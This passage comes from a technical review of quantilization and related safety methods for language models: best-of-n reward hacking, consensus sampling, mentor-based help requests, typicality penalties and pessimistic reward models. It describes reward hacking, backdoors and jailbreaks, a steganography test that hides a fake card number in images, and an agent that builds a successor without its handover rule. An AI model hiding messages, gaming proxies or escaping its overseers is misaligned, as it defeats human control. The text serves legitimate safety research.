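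Image researchers have tried combining several scales, with discouraging results. A defence called "Ensemble everything everywhere" classified noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and combined the answers. Under standard attacks, its accuracy was about 62% on one common set of test images and 48% on another. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, reduced these figures to 11% and 14%. The rule for combining the answers had made it hard for attacks to find changes that would fool the classifier. They designed their attack against a version that averaged the answers instead, and the altered images also fooled the original. So if an optimizer fails to beat a multi-scale check, the optimizer may just be weak. A quantilizer with a moderate q puts less pressure on such a check, because it only ranks samples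 from the base and doesn't search for ways around it.

### Choosing the best of many samples

Best-of-n experiments are closer to quantilization, since they select among whole responses without training the model. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) studied how the quality of the selected response changes as n grows. Their base was Pythia, a language model with 1.4 billion parameters, fine-tuned on examples of instructions and answers. They scored an existing set of 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts, or about 10 million responses in total.

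Khalaf and colleagues treated the scores of a reward model trained on human preferences as the true reward, because having people rate 10 million responses would be impractical. As proxies, they trained much smaller reward models, with 44 million parameters, to imitate that model's preferences. Each proxy learned from 10,000 to 80,000 pairs of responses, and in half of the conditions a random 25% of the labels were wrong.

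In many runs the true reward rose at first and then fell as n increased, while the proxy reward kept rising. The fall was more pronounced with wrong labels, and clearer when the proxy was trained on fewer examples. But in some runs any selection made the responses worse, and in a few the true reward fell or stayed level and then improved at large n. At n = 12,600 the divergence is about 8.4 nats, so all of these changes occurred within the tighter of the two budgets in the Mixtral experiment.

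*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proposes a pessimistic selection rule and attributes such failures to proxies that are accurate only on typical samples. As n grows, the selected sample becomes less typical.

In a second experiment, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post and built a proxy that agreed with the true reward except among the top 5%, where better summaries got lower scores. From only about n = 50 samples onward, a softer rule that picked samples at random but favoured high scores gave about 10% more true reward than taking the highest-scoring one. They defined the reward as the chance that the chosen summary was at least 10% better than a random one.

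The threshold depends on how often each method picks an output from the top 5%, where the proxy is faulty. Best-of-n does so whenever at least one sample falls there, which happens 92% of the time with 50 samples and 40% of the time with 10. A quantilizer does so half the time at q = 0.1 and always at q = 0.05 or below. The researchers built in the fault, so the result doesn't show that real proxies fail on 5% of outputs. If one did fail on its top 5%, even a 0.05-quantilizer would draw every output from the part where the proxy misleads. Its expected harm would still be at most 20 times the base's, but it might gain nothing.

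Khalaf and colleagues recommend measuring the true reward on a sample and setting n where the average peaks. They support this with a theorem that, for any bounded true reward, the average has at most one peak or trough as n increases. The theorem is too general as stated. Suppose the true reward is 1 for responses between the 50th and 70th percentiles of the proxy, 10 for the top 0.1%, and 0 otherwise. The average is then 0.21 at n = 1, 0.26 at n = 2, 0.13 at n = 10 and 6.3 at n = 1,000, so it has both a peak and a trough. A peak found at small n may therefore not be the best setting. More importantly for safety, a catastrophe that occurs once in 100,000 responses would hardly change the average and would usually be absent from a sample of 12,600.

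Best-of-Poisson, another of their methods, draws a random number of samples, with an average of m, and keeps the best. It makes no response more than m times as likely as it is under the base, so the quantilizer's guarantee holds with m in place of 1/q. They don't discuss this bound, which follows from averaging the best-of-n limit over all possible numbers of samples. When proxy scores are percentiles, the method's KL divergence from the base is also within 0.007 nats of the lowest possible for the same average score. Designers can therefore get nearly the best trade-off that a KL penalty allows while still limiting how much more likely any response becomes.

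### Quantilizing a base model directly

No one appears to have published an experiment that quantilizes a purely pretrained language model and measures the harm that the score misses. Khalaf and colleagues come close, but they used a base model already trained to follow instructions, and they measured average quality rather than rare harm. There also appears to be no published replication of the Mixtral experiment.

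Carey's 2019 experiments remain the most direct test of quantilization itself. Carey ranked human recordings by score, kept the best fraction q, and trained a network to imitate those. This order avoids the problem with learned bases, because the selection could not favour errors that the network made later. A quantilizer with a language-model base selects after the model has been trained, so the selection can favour the model's errors.

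Designers could follow Carey's order, first selecting the best-scoring records of careful people and then training on them. They would need many records, because at q = 0.01 only about 4 of the 380 pinball recordings and about 38 of the 3,835 Hopper recordings would remain for training.

The missing experiment would take little compute, since sampling 60,000 conversations of 256 tokens from Mixtral takes about 15 million tokens, including the student's lines. Researchers could rank the conversations by the same sentiment reward and count the silent ones in the top 10%, 1% and 0.1%. If Mixtral falls silent once in 22,000 conversations, the whole sample should contain two or three such cases. Reading the rest of the top 1% alongside conversations led by real teachers would show what else the reward favors at the settings a quantilizer would use.

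## Tests of practical uncertainty-aware methods

Nobody has built the exact pessimistic imitator for language, but existing models can approximate parts of it. Practical methods address uncertainty about what the demonstrator would do and about how good an output is. A quantilizer's bound depends on the demonstrator's probabilities and holds no matter how inaccurate the score is, but most tests on language models have addressed uncertainty about the score.

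### The minimum over several imitators

The most direct approximation is to train several imitators on the careful human's records, give each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns it, and abstain with the remaining probability. The earlier M/q bound applies if every harmful action gets at most M times the human's probability from at least one imitator, which can be a different one for each action.

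The imitators' mistakes therefore must not coincide. Suppose each of three imitators gives some harmful action far too much probability in 10% of situations. If their mistakes are independent, all three err in 0.1% of situations. If nine tenths of each imitator's mistakes come from a cause they all share, all three err in at least 9% of situations, and adding more imitators would hardly help.

Imitators built from base models are similar because their developers trained them on much the same web text. If all three have learned that a lone night operator usually does something reckless, even the lowest probability they give the reckless act is high. They can also all miss the same possibility, such as the operator leaving during a fire, and then they don't ask for help because they agree. Cohen and colleagues wouldn't rely on an ensemble without a strong argument that it covers every important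 hypothesis, and training the same network three times from different random starting points doesn't provide that argument.

### Sampling where models agree

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, give an efficient way to sample from such an ensemble. Designers choose k models, the number s of them that they expect to be safe, and a maximum number of rounds R. In each round, the algorithm:

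1. picks one of the k models at random and draws an output from it;
2. computes the probability that each of the k models gives to that output;
3. returns the output with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest values divided by the average of all k.

If consensus sampling accepts no output in R rounds, it abstains. Suppose k = 3 and s = 2, and the models give a harmful plan probabilities of 0.0001, 0.0003 and 0.5. Choosing a model at random and using its output would produce the plan 17% of the time. Consensus sampling accepts the plan 0.12% of the times it comes up, so one round returns it 0.02% of the time.

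This figure is the average of the two lowest values, and the same cancellation happens for every output. The average of the s lowest probabilities can't exceed the average over the s safe models, whichever those are, and over R rounds the chance of returning an output is at most R times that average. The risk is therefore at most R times the average risk of the safest s models. Nobody has to identify the safe models or define harm in advance. With s = 1 and R = 1, the algorithm returns each output with exactly the lowest probability any model gives it, which is the pessimistic imitator's rule with an ensemble in place of the kept hypotheses.

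Kalai and colleagues also prove that the unsafe models have no more influence than someone who sees R samples from the safe models and chooses one of them or none. Best-of-n sampling gives a proxy utility that power to choose, with n samples instead of R.

The safety bound holds whether or not the models agree, but the algorithm is useful only if they do. Its abstention rate is (1 − Z)^R, where Z is the sum over all outputs of the average of the s lowest probabilities the models assign to each output. When most of the models are safe, the overlap between the safe models, meaning the probability they have in common, sets a minimum for Z. With three models, two of them safe and overlapping by 0.2, the abstention rate is at most 0.9^R. Guaranteeing a rate below 1% then takes 44 rounds, which loosens the risk bound to 44 times the safe models' average risk.

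Language models tend to overlap less on longer texts. If two models each make 1,000 independent two-way choices, one picking the first option with 50% probability and the other with 60%, their overlap over the whole sequence is below 0.7%. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that even harmless language models may overlap very little, citing experiments from an earlier copyright-protection method. They expect more overlap in short or tightly specified outputs, such as yes-or-no decisions and chemical formulas. Splitting a long plan into short decisions doesn't avoid the problem, because the factor R then applies to each decision. With R = 4, ten decisions could multiply the risk by about a million.

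Kalai and colleagues tested the algorithm on steganography, which means hiding a message in an ordinary-looking output. Two of the three sources were ordinary samples from the image generator Janus-Pro-7B, and the third hid a fictitious credit card number in its images. Over 30 prompts, the algorithm never returned an image with a hidden number, whereas picking a source at random would return one a third of the time. The algorithm abstained on 37% of prompts at R = 1, 23% at R = 2, 10% at R = 3 and none at R = 4.

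These rates are close to what the formula predicts. The two ordinary sources are the same model, and the third gives their images a probability of zero, so Z is one half and the expected rates are 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6%. The test confirms that the mechanism works on real image probabilities, but it doesn't show how often separately trained models would agree, because its safe sources overlapped completely.

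*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) reports a harder test, with output distributions derived from Qwen language models and a simulated minority of unsafe models. Consensus sampling abstained in 72% of runs. The paper also proposes a variant that never abstains and instead returns one of the rejected candidates after R rejections. It reports that this variant raises the "safe rate" about fivefold, but that rate counts abstentions as failures because it is the share of all runs that return an answer from a safe model.

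If abstaining is acceptable, as in a pump station that can stop and ask, consensus sampling would do better than the variant. It returned an answer from an unsafe model in about 8% of runs, compared with 17% for the variant. When the unsafe models colluded, the shares were 16% and 32%. The variant's risk bound also has an extra term, which is the abstention rate of consensus sampling multiplied by the chance that the rejected candidate is unsafe. The paper treats this term as negligible, but it isn't when the abstention rate is 72%.

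The hardest assumption to meet for quantilization is that s of the models are safe. Kalai and colleagues expect their method to work better against backdoors, which are hidden triggers for bad behaviour, than against jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's safety training. An attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in more than k − s models, but one jailbreak often works on many models. Fiction learned from the web is like a jailbreak in that it can affect many models at once. If all the models predict a thriller, consensus sampling will usually continue it, as a pessimistic imitator of the web would.

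### Asking a mentor in unfamiliar situations

Instead of comparing imitators, a system can judge whether it has seen a similar situation before. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that never observes how risky its actions are and learns only from what a mentor does when asked. They first consider a case where the possible situations are divided into many small regions, each with its own safe action, so the agent learns nothing about one region from the mentor's answer in another. They prove that an agent that asks for help in only a vanishing share of situations will then almost certainly cause a catastrophe in the long run, even if the mentor never would.

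The problem becomes solvable if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable in the ordinary sense and if advice carries over between similar situations, which Plaut and colleagues call local generalization. Under this second condition, reusing the mentor's action from another situation adds a risk of at most a constant times the distance between the two situations. Their agent keeps a weighted set of candidate policies and usually follows one of them, but it asks for help when it hasn't seen the mentor take the proposed action in a similar situation. Because the candidate policies keep mistakes rare and asking for help limits the risk each mistake adds, the total gap between the agent's risk and the mentor's goes to zero as the planned number of steps grows.

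In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extend this to agents whose actions permanently change what happens next, and prove that such an agent also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the share of steps on which the agent asks for help and the bound on its added risk both shrink as T^(−1/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions describing a situation. For a million steps, this factor is 3% with one dimension, 53% with ten and more than 99% with a thousand. Language models typically represent text with thousands of dimensions, although the number that matters for a given task might be much smaller.

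The paper calls the algorithm "not ready for practical usage". It requires a lot of computation and a perfect measure of similarity. In the paper's example, if the risk of cancer jumps when a spot on an X-ray reaches 3 mm, a good measure has to place a 3 mm spot far from a 3.1 mm spot. Similarly, reports of one alarm and of two alarms use nearly the same words but may call for different actions. The agent in the theorem starts with no data, so records collected in advance could greatly reduce the number of questions.

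This guarantee compares the agent with a careful human, but it assumes that the mentor takes one fixed action in each situation. A quantilizer needs a range of acceptable actions. Designers could still use the distance rule to decide when to quantilize and when to hand over to a person.

In *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025), no mentor is available, and the agent can only act or abstain. The agent starts with a baseline policy that works well on familiar inputs but may behave unpredictably on others. Applied to a quantilizer, this assumes that designers already have the trustworthy base they are trying to obtain. Ebtekar and Cohen describe an agent that hands over to a mentor when its expected reward falls too low, but they have no computable version to test. They also warn that the agent might build a successor without the handover rule, and that the mentor might be unable to stop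 this successor.

### Penalizing atypical responses

*From Curiosity to Caution* addresses uncertainty about the reward score. Its method, called caution, trains a small network to predict a reward model's internal signals on a language model's typical responses. The network predicts poorly on responses unlike its training examples, so its error measures how unfamiliar a response is. Best-of-n selection then subtracts a multiple of this error from each response's reward before choosing the highest.

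The researchers sampled up to 512 answers per question from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They trained the error network only on answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but also tested it on harder mathematics (MATH-500) and mixed reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard). The table gives the percentage of selected answers that were correct.

| Test | Reward model alone, at its best n | Reward model alone, n = 512 | Reward minus penalty, n = 512 | Penalty alone, n = 512 |
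|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

Caution clearly reduced the damage from heavy selection. But on the two unfamiliar tests, choosing the most typical answer and ignoring the reward model worked better than combining typicality with reward. Much of the benefit on those tests came from disregarding a poor reward model. The choice of signals also mattered. In a separate comparison on GSM8K, a penalty based on a random network's outputs reached at most 74.9% at n = 512, while caution reached 81.0%.

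A typical response resembles what the language model usually writes, which isn't necessarily what a careful human would do. Suppose a base model switches off the alarm in one plan out of 1,000. With 512 samples, there is a 40% chance that at least one plan does this. If that plan reads like a normal log entry, the penalty for atypical responses is small, and a proxy that rewards fewer alarms will select it. A pessimistic base that matched the careful operator would almost never produce this plan. The penalty can also reject a safe plan because its format is unusual.

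The best-of-n bound holds with any score, so adding caution doesn't change it. Caution may reduce actual harm well below the bound, but only harm from responses that the error network rates as unusual. *From Curiosity to Caution* criticizes an earlier method for keeping the whole distribution of selected responses close to the base, because this suppresses good unusual responses along with bad ones. But a limit on probabilities applies regardless of content, so it can also protect against harms that nobody has anticipated.

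### Training the reward model to be pessimistic

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) change the reward model itself in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on a reward learned from people's preferences. Their method repeatedly uses the current reward model for best-of-n selection, then adjusts the reward model to lower the selected responses' scores relative to those of responses from a reference policy. A second term in the training objective keeps the reward model consistent with the recorded preferences. A response should then keep a high score only if the data support it.

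On a dataset of Reddit posts and summaries, the win rate of best-of-n summaries against human-written ones rose from 32.0% to 39.2%. Xu and colleagues also trained a policy on the pessimistic reward with no KL penalty. It performed well despite moving far from the data distribution, which suggests that distance from the base is a poor guide to summary quality.

Without a limit on distance from the base distribution, a quantilizer offers no protection, since it can then choose any action with certainty. Xu and colleagues prove that selection with the pessimistic reward achieves about as much average reward as selection with any other reward model whose choices the preference data cover. People comparing summaries provide no evidence about a rare catastrophe they never saw.

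### What each method requires

The methods differ in what designers must trust, how often the system stops, what resources it needs to run, and whether they keep any bound relative to a careful human.

| Method | What designers must trust | Abstention | Computing cost | Bound relative to a careful human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum over imitators | For each harm, at least one member is close to the human | Rises with disagreement | Every member scores every output | Yes, with factor M/q |
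| Consensus sampling | At least s of the k models | 0% to 37% with images, 72% with Qwen distributions | Up to R samples, each scored by k models | Only if the s models are close to the human |
| Asking when unfamiliar | The mentor and the measure of similarity | Falls slowly if situations have many dimensions | High for the proven algorithm | Yes, but very weak in many dimensions |
| Caution | The base and the sample of typical responses | Never | One more score per response, at about the cost of the reward model | No |
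| Pessimistic reward model | The preference data | Never | An extra stage of training | No |

The two methods that always answer also provide no bound relative to a careful human. They have no way to respond when every available output might be one the human would refuse to produce.

### Agreement as a base for quantilization

Designers could combine consensus sampling with selection by score, although no published experiment appears to have done so. They would fine-tune several base models, preferably from different developers, on the records of different careful operators. They would then run one round of consensus sampling 1,000 times and keep the highest-scoring plan among those accepted. The probability of ending up with any given plan would be at most 1,000 times its average probability under the safe models.

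The benefit depends on the overlap. If each round accepts a plan 1% of the time, the designers choose among about ten plans, and the winner averages roughly the 91st percentile. Choosing among ten plans from a single trusted model would give the same improvement with a risk factor of 10 instead of 1,000. The extra factor of 100 comes from not knowing which models to trust, and it is acceptable only if the safe models' own rate of catastrophe is low enough. For instance, a rate of one in 100 million plans would keep the bound at one in 100,000.

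Standard forms could reduce this drawback, because three models are far more likely to agree on a valve number, a setting and a person to call than on three paragraphs of free text. The overlap would be easy to measure by sampling plans from each model and having the others score them. A high overlap would make the method usable, but it wouldn't show that the models had learned care from the operators rather than a common habit from the web.
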